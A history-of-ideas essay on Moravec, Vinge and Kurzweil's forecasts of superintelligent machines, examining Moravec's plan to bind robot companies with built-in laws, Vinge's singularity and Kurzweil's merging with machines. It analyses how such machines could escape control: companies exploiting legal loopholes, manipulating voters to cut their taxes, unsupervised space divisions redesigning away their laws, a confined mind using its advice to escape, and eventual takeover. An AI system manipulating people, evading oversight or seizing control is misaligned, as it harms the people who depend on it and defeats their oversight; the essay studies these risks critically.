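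Companies can also move, unlike the oil fields that support Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, Moravec's favourite examples of rich and idle populations. He expected large countries to matter less and people to form small "tribes", each taxing the companies on its land. Since the companies would not need trained workers, a poor country could attract them with lower taxes. In the example above, if a tribe had to match a rival's rate of 10%, its pensions would shrink from 60 units to 20. Moravec accepted that tribes that taxed too heavily would drive companies away, and thought they would learn to expect less. He told Blair that international regulations might protect the countries that could not protect themselves, perhaps through something like the World Bank.

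Moravec did not share Nilsson's psychological worry. He argued that people had evolved for a life of leisure, since a hunter-gatherer in a good location could pick enough berries or catch enough fish in an afternoon to last several days. He thought the constant hard work of civilisation was unnatural, and he called the robot economy "paradise with plumbing". Besides the Gulf states, he offered Switzerland as a hint of how contented people in such an economy might be. But most Swiss people work, as he acknowledged, and in both places immigrants do many of the unpleasant jobs.

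### How people would stay in charge

Pensioners who depend on superintelligent companies need some way to make those companies pay, and Moravec proposed that they rely mainly on their votes. He saw no reason to let robots vote, and called the vote one of the very few advantages people would retain. He expected voters in the twenty-first century to be concerned chiefly with protecting their retirement benefits. He had few qualms about keeping very superior machines "in disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it, much as evolution built worker ants.

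The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and make contracts but have no right to life. A government could fine, restrict or dissolve a robot company, and pay other companies to use force if it resisted. Moravec thought it would be far better to build the law into the company's mind. Its reasoning programs would be immensely powerful, but much simpler programs would decide which outcomes it wanted. If a toy company worked out that a poisonous paint would save money, the simple programs would score any plan that used the paint so low that the company would not want to carry it out. Moravec suggested that governments install all corporate law this way, including human rights, as an elaborate version of Asimov's laws of robotics.

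Moravec expected some of these companies to find "creative interpretations" of the laws, so there would have to be a period of adjustment. This understates the problem, because the machines looking for loopholes would be far more intelligent than the people closing them. Wiener had warned that people might discover a mistake in a machine's purpose only after it had done the damage. Good had hoped that his machine would explain how to control it. Moravec's companies would presumably answer questions about their own loopholes if the law required it, but their answers would depend on how they interpreted that law.

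Moravec added "police" clauses for cases where the built-in laws failed through accident or human malice. Law-abiding companies would have to unite against an outlaw company, by refusing to deal with it or by using force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large split into competitors, so that no company could overpower the rest. The laws would also limit the powers that companies could sell to people, who have no built-in laws and might want to hurt each other.

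Moravec also considered people who wanted to become machines, by uploading or by replacing their bodies part by part. He thought that a person turned into an expandable robot could trample the planet, even by accident, but that a ban would only drive such people into hiding. He proposed letting everyone on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there. He thought voters might let them leave behind one copy of themselves, altered to prefer staying.

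### Where the scheme breaks down

Moravec describes several ways for the machines to escape these controls, sometimes without remarking on what they do to his plan.

The companies would have to please human customers to survive. Basic goods would be too cheap to bring in much profit, so companies would compete to invent new pleasures, building ever more accurate models of human psychology to do so. Moravec writes that the superintelligences, "just doing their job", would manipulate people with subtle cues, as adults redirect toddlers. He does not connect this with elections, but the consumers are also the voters. A company that can make someone want a product can probably also make them want a lower corporate tax, without breaking any law, and taxation would be its largest expense. Voters could try to outlaw political persuasion, but they would have to notice it and care about it, and the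 companies might influence both.

The problem is simpler in space, where nobody votes or collects taxes. Moravec expected high taxes and safety rules on Earth to push dangerous research out to self-expanding robot factories in the asteroids, like those he had imagined in 1978. A research division there would obey its parent company and send its designs back by radio. When a parent company failed, its division would be left unsupervised and become what Moravec, speaking to Platt, called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These abandoned divisions would rarely face the situations that their built-in laws covered, and the laws would matter less each time the divisions redesigned themselves.

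The controls on Earth make these orphans more likely. Governments are supposed to keep companies in line with competition and the threat of dissolution, and each company they close might leave a division behind in space. Suppose 100 companies have such divisions, 1% of the companies fail each year (with new ones taking their place), and one abandoned division in ten manages to survive on its own. The chance that no orphan survives in 50 years is

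(1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^(100 × 50) = 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.7%

These figures are invented, and stricter rules could improve them, for example by requiring every division to shut itself down if it lost contact with Earth. But a single surviving orphan could build others. The people who had left Earth to become machines would be out there too, and built-in laws would never have bound them.

Moravec called both groups "Exes", for ex-companies and ex-humans. He thought they would mostly remain decent, because they would live for a very long time and remember everyone they had dealt with, so a cheat would soon find no partners. This is a fair argument about how Exes would treat each other, but it is weaker for pensioners on Earth, who would have little that an Ex wanted and could do little to damage its reputation among other Exes. Moravec expected an Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours to be "eaten",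 and thought this might happen routinely to people who stayed too long on Earth before leaving.

Moravec suggested extending the police clauses to defend the planet. However, the rules that made the companies safe for people would also make them worse at protecting people. Taxes, antitrust rules and human customers would have slowed the companies down, while the Exes would be free to improve themselves as fast as they could. Moravec wrote that space would develop more rapidly than "Earth's tame economy".

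Platt asked whether companies programmed to compete would look for loopholes and cheat on their taxes, as companies do now. Moravec said there might always be a malfunction that produced a rogue, and brought up the police and antitrust clauses. Platt replied that these were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable.

"It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how people created it, and that designing the machines and the laws controlling them would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He expected the best minds of the century to work on it. Albus had asked Congress's advisers to consider retraining and stock plans, which people could correct if they went wrong, but Moravec's laws would have to be nearly right before the companies became superintelligent.

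Even if the laws worked on Earth, he did not expect the retirement to last. He told Platt that the machines in space would surpass those on Earth and eventually be tempted to use the planet for their own purposes. He did not think humanity would survive long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He refused to call it a demise because he regarded the robots as humanity's children.

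## Vinge's singularity and the loss of control over the rescuer, 1983–1993

Moravec presented his idea of universal robots at a NASA symposium near Cleveland in March 1993, where Vernor Vinge was also a main speaker. Moravec had proposed a pension for the people whom the machines would replace. Vinge, by contrast, began *The Coming Technological Singularity* by predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

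Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words on the idea in the magazine *Omni*. The piece is the earliest use recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that once people had created intelligences greater than their own, history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought science fiction writers had already run into this problem, because an intelligible story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and so prevent superintelligence.

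### Four routes and a deadline

Vinge's 1993 paper lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
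- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge was more confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive because he saw four possible routes to it. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, there would be a 94% chance that at least one worked. But Vinge acknowledged that all except the biological route depended largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, the chance would drop to 75%.

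Vinge also based his date on hardware trends, citing Moravec's *Mind Children*. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this kind of claim for thirty years, so Vinge committed to a range. He would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge acknowledged that the hardware estimate was uncertain. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate of a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, engineers would close the smaller gap by about 2012 and the larger one by about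 2059. Vinge thought that if the larger estimate was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complicated machines. No machine would ever wake up, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

Vinge (2010) stood by his dates. The singularity did not happen before 2005, and in December 2026, with just over four years of the window left, the forecast looks far better than most thirty-year predictions about AI. Whether it will happen by 2030 depends partly on how the singularity is defined. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, defined it as the creation of beings that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI systems have surpassed the best people in some fields, from chess to parts of mathematics, but not in every field, and human affairs are still more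 or less intelligible.

In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge wrote that he would bet on software running into a permanent limit if engineers kept building large systems by conventional, deterministic programming. If the most powerful systems came from unpredictable, "biological" methods instead, the singularity was probably on its way. Developers now train their most capable AI systems rather than writing out the behaviour line by line. Vinge would have had reason to find this encouraging or alarming, since it matches his sign that the singularity was probably coming.

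### What he did to Good's machine

Vinge quotes Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine, his account of the intelligence explosion and his proviso that the machine be docile, but leaves out Good's opening claim that human survival depends on the machine. He then rejects the proviso. He writes that Good understood the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences, and that such a machine would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

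This criticism of Good is harsh, since in 1970 he had described a machine getting rid of its opponents by giving advice. Vinge cites only the 1965 paper. The comparison with rabbits shows only that a much more intelligent being is unlikely to serve a less intelligent one by accident. Unlike rabbits, which did not design people or influence their goals, engineers would have some influence over a machine's goals. Vinge needs a separate argument that they could not use that influence to keep control.

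Vinge explains the speed of the change by comparing it with evolution. Animals solve new problems mostly by natural selection, which tests possibilities on living creatures over many generations. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the experiments faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left other animals, and they could also work on building more intelligent machines.

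Vinge calls the arrival of superhuman minds the singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He took the word from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point where a simple model stops working, and later stressed that he did not expect anything to become infinite. Von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, but Vinge thought he still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge argued that without superhuman minds, progress would produce only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

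In a 1995 interview recorded by Elon University, Vinge said that what lies beyond the singularity is "completely unknowable". If this were literally true, nobody could promise that the machines would save people or predict that they would kill them, and there would be no reason to prefer one way of building them to another.

The economist Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, but Good was not among them. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking any further. In his replies, Vinge kept his intuition but claimed only that progress after the singularity would be qualitatively less understandable than progress before it. The 1993 paper is also consistent only with this weaker claim, because it goes on to describe what the new era might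 be like.

### Whether competition makes it inevitable

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage, so a law or custom against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Cade had made a similar argument about rival governments, and Moravec had used it against the idea of one country stopping alone, but Vinge extended it to a world in which everyone is afraid of the technology.

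This is hard to reconcile with his remark about tools. A government that races for superintelligence presumably hopes to use it, but if the finished machine will obey nobody, winning the race is worth no more than losing it. In the terms of Cade's dilemma, handing power to one's own machine (*b*) is then no better than falling under a rival's (*c*). A government that accepted Vinge's warning would therefore not be tempted to race, and should hold back if there is even the faintest hope that its rival will too.

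Countries that understood the danger might still be tempted by the steps leading to it. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Suppose ten countries would each lose 100 units if the machines ran out of control. The next advance is worth 2 units to the country that makes it, and has a 1% chance of setting off the runaway. That country's expected loss is only 1 unit, so it goes ahead, although the ten together can expect to lose 10.

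A treaty might be. If the other countries detect a violation with probability *v* and can then impose a penalty *F*, the violator's expected gain is

2 − 1 − *vF*

which is negative once *vF* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 5 units, inspectors would have to catch slightly more than one violation in five. Vinge's argument therefore assumes that detection is almost hopeless or that nobody would enforce the penalty. He defends neither assumption. The only prohibition he mentions is the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

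Arms control had a mixed record in 1993. The United States and the Soviet Union had recently destroyed a whole class of nuclear missiles under a treaty that let each side inspect the other. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no such inspections, and the Soviet Union had secretly broken it on a large scale. Software is easy to copy and hide, so it resembles germs more than missiles, which supports Vinge's argument. But he also expected superhuman machines to need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain, and a building full of computers is harder to hide than a program. Inspection would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper. A permanent ban therefore looks very difficult, but this does not rule out delaying the singularity by decades.

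A treaty also needs a shared interest, and there were signs of one at the symposium. In the panel discussion printed in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the Mars researcher Carol Stoker asked whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, answered that there was "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go". If none of the competitors wants to get there, they have a shared reason to negotiate.

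Vinge's later remarks strengthen the case for negotiating. In 1998 he imagined two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win a final victory, spying on each other with better and better technology until the race came down to a few hours in which both took enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event", and said a slow transition would be much safer. However, Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, recalls that he and Vinge agreed in 2008 that misguided attempts to suppress research might only drive it into places where it was harder to control.

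Vinge was also suspicious of his own side. In 1998, one commentator argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, but observed that making these two claims together had helped many successful ideologies, whether or not the claims were true.

### Confinement and rules

If people can't prevent such machines, they might still contain them. Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines physically or building rules into them, so that people could examine the results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

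Vinge thought confining a superintelligent machine was impractical because it would think so much faster than its keepers. A machine that ran a million times faster would have years to think for every few minutes of theirs. If they took its advice, sooner or later some of that advice would also help it escape. This objection applies even to a careful laboratory with no competitors, but only if people use the machine's advice. Ignoring the advice would be safer, but then the machine could not rescue anybody.

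Vinge instead objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. This repeats the inevitability argument. Under an enforceable treaty, a restricted machine would only have to be useful, and Vinge gives no reason why it couldn't be.

Vinge thought most people pictured the wrong kind of superintelligence, a human-like mind running at high speed, which he called "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would be qualitatively better. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, however fast, would ever add up to one human insight. If a weakly superhuman mind could already talk its way out of confinement, a strongly superhuman one would presumably be even harder to contain.

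### From extinction to benevolent gods

Vinge found the idea of obedient machines attractive. He imagined a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner in every way, which could satisfy the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. The universe would fill with "benevolent gods", and he thought one of his own wishes might be to become one. Good had hoped for roughly this outcome, in which machines would provide for everyone and solve problems that people cannot.

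At the other extreme, humanity could become physically extinct, though Vinge did not think this was necessarily the most frightening outcome. People keep animals for many purposes, and a strongly superhuman mind might likewise use minds of about human ability as components of larger systems. Some would do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, except for a single-minded dedication to their task that would put a person in a mental hospital. They might be the closest thing to human beings left, but nobody would want to call their survival a rescue.

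How the machines would treat people therefore matters as much as whether they let people live. Vinge cites a principle he remembered from Good, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He recalled hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it, and he appealed for help in his notes.

The rule has some force in an intelligence explosion, because a machine deciding what to do with people can expect to become the inferior of the next generation of machines. But its successors may not care how it behaved. If the machine loses *k* by being kind to people, kind treatment from its successors is worth *B* to it, and its own kindness raises the chance of that treatment by *d*, then it benefits from following the rule only if *dB* > *k*. Nobody has shown that *d* is above zero, though it might be if the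 successors learn their conduct from their makers or expect superiors of their own to be watching. Vinge said most of his friends did not believe in the rule because its benefit was so hard to spell out. He suggested that if people could follow it themselves, that would be some evidence that such kindness is possible. The human treatment of animals, on which he had based his worst scenarios, is not very promising evidence.

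### Intelligence amplification

Vinge argued that nobody could stop the singularity, but that people would still start it and might choose a better way to do so. He therefore turned from building a separate mind to intelligence amplification, which means making people more intelligent through tools, networks and interfaces. He thought this was already happening, largely unnoticed. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

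Good had treated partnerships between people and computers as a stage on the way to his machine. Vinge thought they could lead to the singularity by themselves, and more easily than AI could. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in people, so building on human abilities should be easier than working out what people are and then building machines with all the same qualities.

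Many of Vinge's projects were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, to encourage research on how the two could work together. He proposed software that would let a group on a local network work almost as one organism, with members' expertise separated from their egos. He also thought the internet might reach the singularity first. He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their complexity without the advice people gave each other on Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

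His more ambitious projects cast doubt on the claim that this route is easier. A direct link to the brain carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke patients and might not need very precise wiring. Tapping the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but people would first have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes precisely. Adding a fast new channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder, and Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes. So to go much beyond better screens and networks, researchers would still have to work out a good deal of what people are. Chess also gives reason for doubt. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played the kind of match Vinge wanted, with a computer on each side, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little.

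If amplification worked, nobody would have to control a separate superintelligent machine, because the superintelligence would be partly human. Vinge had hoped that this would make it clearly safer. By the end of his list of projects he was no longer sure, and said only that they should be considered and might give people more options. One of his early readers had warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People at his workshop had a milder version of the same worry, recorded in the NASA proceedings as a possible division between those who depended on networks and the general public. Vinge added that evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one based on a human.

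### What could survive a good outcome

In his closing pages Vinge supposes that people could have the singularity exactly as they wanted it. He thinks they would ask to become their own successors, and that nobody would need to die. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves.

Even then, Vinge argues, a mind that never grows cannot live for ever in any interesting sense, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape. In his own paper in the symposium proceedings, Moravec estimates that 10¹⁵ bits are enough to encode a human brain. If a mind of that size stored 1,000 new bits every second, it would be full in about 32,000 years and could then learn something only by forgetting something else. To avoid this it would have to grow, and Vinge asks what fellow-feeling such an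 enormous mind could have with "the soul that it was originally".

Vinge thought the boundaries between minds would be uncertain too. Strongly superhuman beings would probably communicate far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves, growing or shrinking to suit the problem. Moravec had expected something similar and recommended it. Vinge was less sure how to judge it. He thought such a world could let people truly know one another, but it also looked much like the worst case he had described earlier. He concluded that it would not fit a "classical frame of good and evil" designed for separate and unchanging minds.

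Vinge thought that "much of what we value (knowledge, memory, thought) need never be lost", but his list did not include the individual person. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies, he found some comfort in bacteria, which compete but also pass genes to one another, so useful genes can survive even when the bacteria that carried them lose out. He hoped that minds after the singularity might live the same way and avoid cold extinction, though they would have no lasting self.

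The 1993 paper names no danger that superintelligence would remove. Vinge came closer to naming one in later years. In 1998 he told critics that self-destruction seemed quite plausible to him, and that the peaceful 1990s might be a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became widely available. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon". Despite its resemblance to Good's view, this means only that humanity will probably reach the singularity if it avoids catastrophe, not that the singularity would prevent catastrophe. Vinge immediately added that the singularity could itself be catastrophic.

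According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted his talk on a future without a singularity, Vinge also thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were the best hope for long-term survival. When the moderator of the 1993 panel asked the speakers to name one technology they wished for, he had chosen a cheap way to lift heavy loads into orbit. Good had made survival depend on a superintelligent machine, but in Vinge's paper, subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", people must first survive the arrival of superintelligence, which might then rescue them if they are lucky.

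## Kurzweil's promise of survival by merging with machines, 1990–2001

Ray Kurzweil promised that most people then living could survive the singularity, whereas Vinge doubted that an individual could survive even the best one. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) advised readers to look after their health "the old fashioned way for just a little while longer", because most of them would probably live to see the singularity.

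Kurzweil's companies had made machines that read print aloud and software that took dictation. He ended his first book on machine intelligence, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, and later admitted that he had found it difficult to see beyond that. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He expected no clear distinction between people and computers by 2099. He knew Vinge's paper but thought people could say a good deal about what lay beyond the singularity.

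### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns. It covers any process that uses the results of one stage to produce the next, which for him includes biological evolution and technology. Engineers use computers to design better computers, so improvements come faster. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it.

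Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 calculating machines, beginning with equipment from the 1890 US census. Computing speed per dollar had risen through five kinds of technology, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and every year by the end of the century. He expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by about 2019 and to start stacking circuits in three dimensions.

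The 2001 essay includes a simple model of this growth. Let *V* be the speed of computing that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed:

*V* = *aW*

d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *abW*. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, like money at compound interest, and the solution is

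*W* = *W*₀e^(*abt*)

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start. Speed grows exponentially too, because it is a fixed multiple of knowledge.

To get faster growth than this, Kurzweil adds the assumption that spending on computing also rises exponentially. If spending grows as e^(*gt*), then d*W*/d*t* = *ab*e^(*gt*)*W*, and

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*ab*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. For example, if computing power doubles every two years at first and spending doubles every decade, computing power will be doubling every year after ten years and every six months after twenty. (Kurzweil makes a slip in his own algebra. His final formula reduces to an exponential of *t*², which grows more slowly than a double exponential. The curve he fits to the historical data has the right form.)

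Both assumptions can fail. Spending that started at 1% of the world economy and doubled every five years would consume all of it in about 33 years, if the economy stayed the same size. If better computers become harder to invent, so that speed rises only with the square root of knowledge, the same feedback makes speed grow only linearly. Kurzweil considered it cautious to assume that speed rises in proportion to knowledge, because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. His graph supports him for the twentieth century, but it can't show that the pattern must continue. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his forecasts, says he treats the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

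Kurzweil's argument was weaker when he extended the law from computing to progress in general. He claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate reached by its end; continuous growth would give about 14,800 years. A more serious problem is that progress has no unit of measurement, so it is hard to say whether its rate has doubled.

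### One brain for $1,000

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a figure he called conservatively high. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by about 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. His estimate was 200 times Moravec's 1999 figure.

In 1999 Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to match one human brain by about 2020. In 2001 he used a model to estimate that the same sum would match one brain by about 2023 and all human brains, assuming ten billion people, by about 2049. He argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's power would hardly matter, because if the brain were a thousand times more powerful than he thought, computers would match it only about nine years later.

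Nvidia rates the RTX 5080, a graphics card it launched at $999 in January 2025, at about 1,800 trillion operations a second. That is 9% of Kurzweil's figure, but the rating relies on very short numbers and some favourable counting. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the card performs about 56 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of his figure. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and allowing for inflation would roughly double both percentages. If the computing power that $1,000 buys now doubles every two years, it will reach his target between about 2030 and 2040. That would make his forecast about 7 to 17 years too early, which is not bad given that it required computing to improve several millionfold.

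Kurzweil knew that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He expected the software to come partly from copying the brain's design and partly from training artificial neural networks. He also made forecasts about society, many of which failed. Future and Cosmos' *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares his forecast for life expectancy with the actual figure, and The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* lists his expectation that most people would have neural implants in the 2020s.

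| Forecast from 1999 | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations a second | 2009 | Right, with a good graphics card |
| People do most routine business with a "virtual personality" | 2009 | Wrong |
| A supercomputer matches his figure for the brain | 2010 | About 2012 |
| Life expectancy passes 100 | 2019 | 78.9 years in the United States |
| Computers read and understand documents | By 2020 | Roughly right, a little late |
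| Most people have neural implants | 2020s | A small number of patients by 2026 |
| People largely accept machines' claims to be conscious | 2029 | Still disputed in 2026 |

In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, flatly denies that AI systems are conscious. The article also quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who expects many researchers to take the possibility seriously fairly soon.

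Kurzweil was good at predicting what computers would be able to do and bad at predicting how soon people would change their bodies and habits. One reason is that faster computers don't speed everything up. Researchers may have to wait about twenty years to show that a treatment adds twenty years to people's lives.

### Rescue from disease, scarcity and death

Good had been vague about what threatened humanity, whereas Kurzweil had in mind troubles that everyone already has. He wrote in 1999 that people and their computers would solve the old problems "of need, if not desire", and he expected gene therapies and replacement organs to defeat disease. In his account, superhuman minds would be "transcendent servants" to people who preferred to remain biological, using only a trivial part of their powers to satisfy those people's wishes.

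Kurzweil relied on economic growth to end scarcity. He expected it to outrun the cost of supporting people who lived much longer, whereas Moravec proposed a pension. In January 2001 he argued that the boom of the 1990s was not a bubble, that share prices ought to triple, and that the rate of growth would double about every decade. Growth would then reach 14% a year by 2021, starting from 3.5%, a figure he thought too low. The Nasdaq share index had already begun to fall, and it eventually lost more than three quarters of its value. The American economy has since grown by about 2% a year on average.

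His promise about death had two stages. Medicine would first keep people alive until the necessary technology arrived. He claimed that human longevity was increasing by almost half a year every year, and that "within ten years" it would increase by more than a year every year. Suppose someone has 30 years left to live, and each year of research adds *g* years to that. They will live for another

30/(1 − *g*)

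years, which comes to about 33 if *g* is 0.1 and 60 if it is 0.5. Once *g* reaches 1 there is no limit, apart from accidents and violence. Futurists call this threshold longevity escape velocity.

The ten years ended in 2011. In 2026 Kurzweil was predicting that people would reach the threshold by 2032, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026). His predicted date has moved 21 years later over 25 years. Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026) reports that scientists are intrigued but far from convinced.

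In the second stage, people would become software. A person's memories, skills and personality would form a "mind file", which could move to new hardware as the old wore out. Survival would then depend on keeping good backups, and anyone who failed to do so would have to reload an old copy and repeat their recent past. Kurzweil admitted that files do not last by themselves. Magnetic tapes from a 1970 computer, for example, are hard to read now, so an uploaded person would need somebody to keep converting their file to current formats.

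For a selfish person, death is a stronger reason to build the machines than asteroids are. An adult alive in 2001 was practically certain to die within a century or so without a remedy. If *p*, the chance of being lost without the machines, is 100%, any chance of rescue is an improvement, however dangerous the machines are. But humanity has always survived the deaths of its members, so humanity's *p* is much lower. Someone who accepts a 30% risk of catastrophe to escape old age also imposes that risk on children who could otherwise have grown up and had children of their own.

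### Replacing the brain in stages

The machines that were to save people from death could also displace them. In one of the book's dialogues, an imaginary reader asks how people will fare against computers that make human thought trivial. Kurzweil replies that the more technologically sophisticated civilisation always wins, and mentions the Neanderthals and the native peoples of the Americas. When the reader suggests that people will have to join the machines if they can't beat them, he says, "That's exactly what we're going to do."

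Kurzweil expected people to make this change gradually, often for medical reasons, rather than in a single operation like Moravec's patient. Some patients with Parkinson's disease already had electrodes in their brains, and some deaf people could use a telephone with the help of an implant in the inner ear. By about 2030, he thought, people would be able to swallow or inject billions of robots the size of blood cells. These would travel through the brain's capillaries, communicate with nearby neurons, add new connections and leave on command. People would do more and more of their thinking with the artificial parts, until the original brain no longer mattered much.

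Kurzweil cited an experiment in San Diego as evidence that biological neurons would work with electronic ones. Researchers connected artificial neurons to those of spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as an entirely biological one. This supports the idea that electronics can imitate a few neurons, but it has little bearing on whether a person would survive having all their neurons replaced.

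Kurzweil raised that problem himself, and in the 2001 essay he argues it through with himself as the example:

1. The atoms in his body are constantly changing, so he must be a pattern, like the shape that water makes as it flows around rocks in a stream.
2. If somebody copied his brain while he slept, the copy would have the same pattern. But if they then told him that they no longer needed his old brain, he would object, because he would still be there.
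3. If surgeons replaced his brain a little at a time, he would feel like the same person after every step, and his friends would agree.
4. The result of this gradual replacement is the same as if they had made the copy and destroyed the original. It therefore seems to kill him too, even though nobody notices him go missing.
5. Yet nature also replaces his atoms gradually. By the same reasoning, he is always dying and giving way to someone very similar.

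The fourth step is doubtful. Engineers could replace a bridge girder by girder while traffic crosses it, or build a second bridge and blow up the first. The results could be identical, but only in the first case does one bridge stay in use throughout. Someone who thinks a person is a continuous process can therefore accept gradual replacement and refuse to be copied, but they would still have to say how gradual it must be. Replacing the whole brain in a second looks very much like making a copy, and there is no obvious point between a second and thirty years at which replacement becomes slow enough for the person to survive.

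As with Moravec's button, trying the procedure would not settle the question, because the person who emerged would say it had worked whether or not it had. Kurzweil accepted that no objective test can detect consciousness. He predicted that people would believe the machines anyway, but conceded this was "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument". When his imaginary reader complained in 1999 that she still couldn't see how she herself would end up in the machine, he called the problem "a little glitch".

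If implants expanded someone's mind a trillionfold, as Kurzweil proposed, the original brain would do a trillionth of the thinking, or about a thirtieth of a second's worth in a thousand years. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Fortune that people who enhance themselves radically may "unbeknownst to them, end their life in the process", even if the chips preserve consciousness. Fourmilab's 2011 review of Kurzweil's 1999 book calls it very doubtful that minds 10²⁴ times as powerful as a human brain would still have motives and goals understandable to people today.

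### Who survives, and who has to act

Moravec and Kurzweil expected much the same world at the end of the twenty-first century but described it in opposite ways. Moravec thought that machines would replace the human race and carry on its culture, while Kurzweil insisted that civilisation would "remain human" because its machines would descend from human designs. But Kurzweil also expected some of the intelligences calling themselves human in 2099 never to have been biological people, so their existence would not save anyone. His main addition to Moravec's picture was the hope that people alive when he wrote would be among these intelligences as individuals, with their own memories and names. Moravec and Vinge had both doubted that separate selves would last.

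Kurzweil warned that students would soon be able to make germs more dangerous than nuclear weapons, that self-copying robots might multiply out of control, and that somebody could put "spy" robots in the water supply to control people's thoughts. He still expected people to use these technologies mostly for good, and took some comfort from computer viruses, which had done far less harm than people feared. The comparison is weak because programmers improve their defences after each attack, and an engineered plague might not leave enough people to learn from it. Kurzweil replied that people would take a deadly threat more seriously. He opposed the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up whole technologies, but supported narrower bans.

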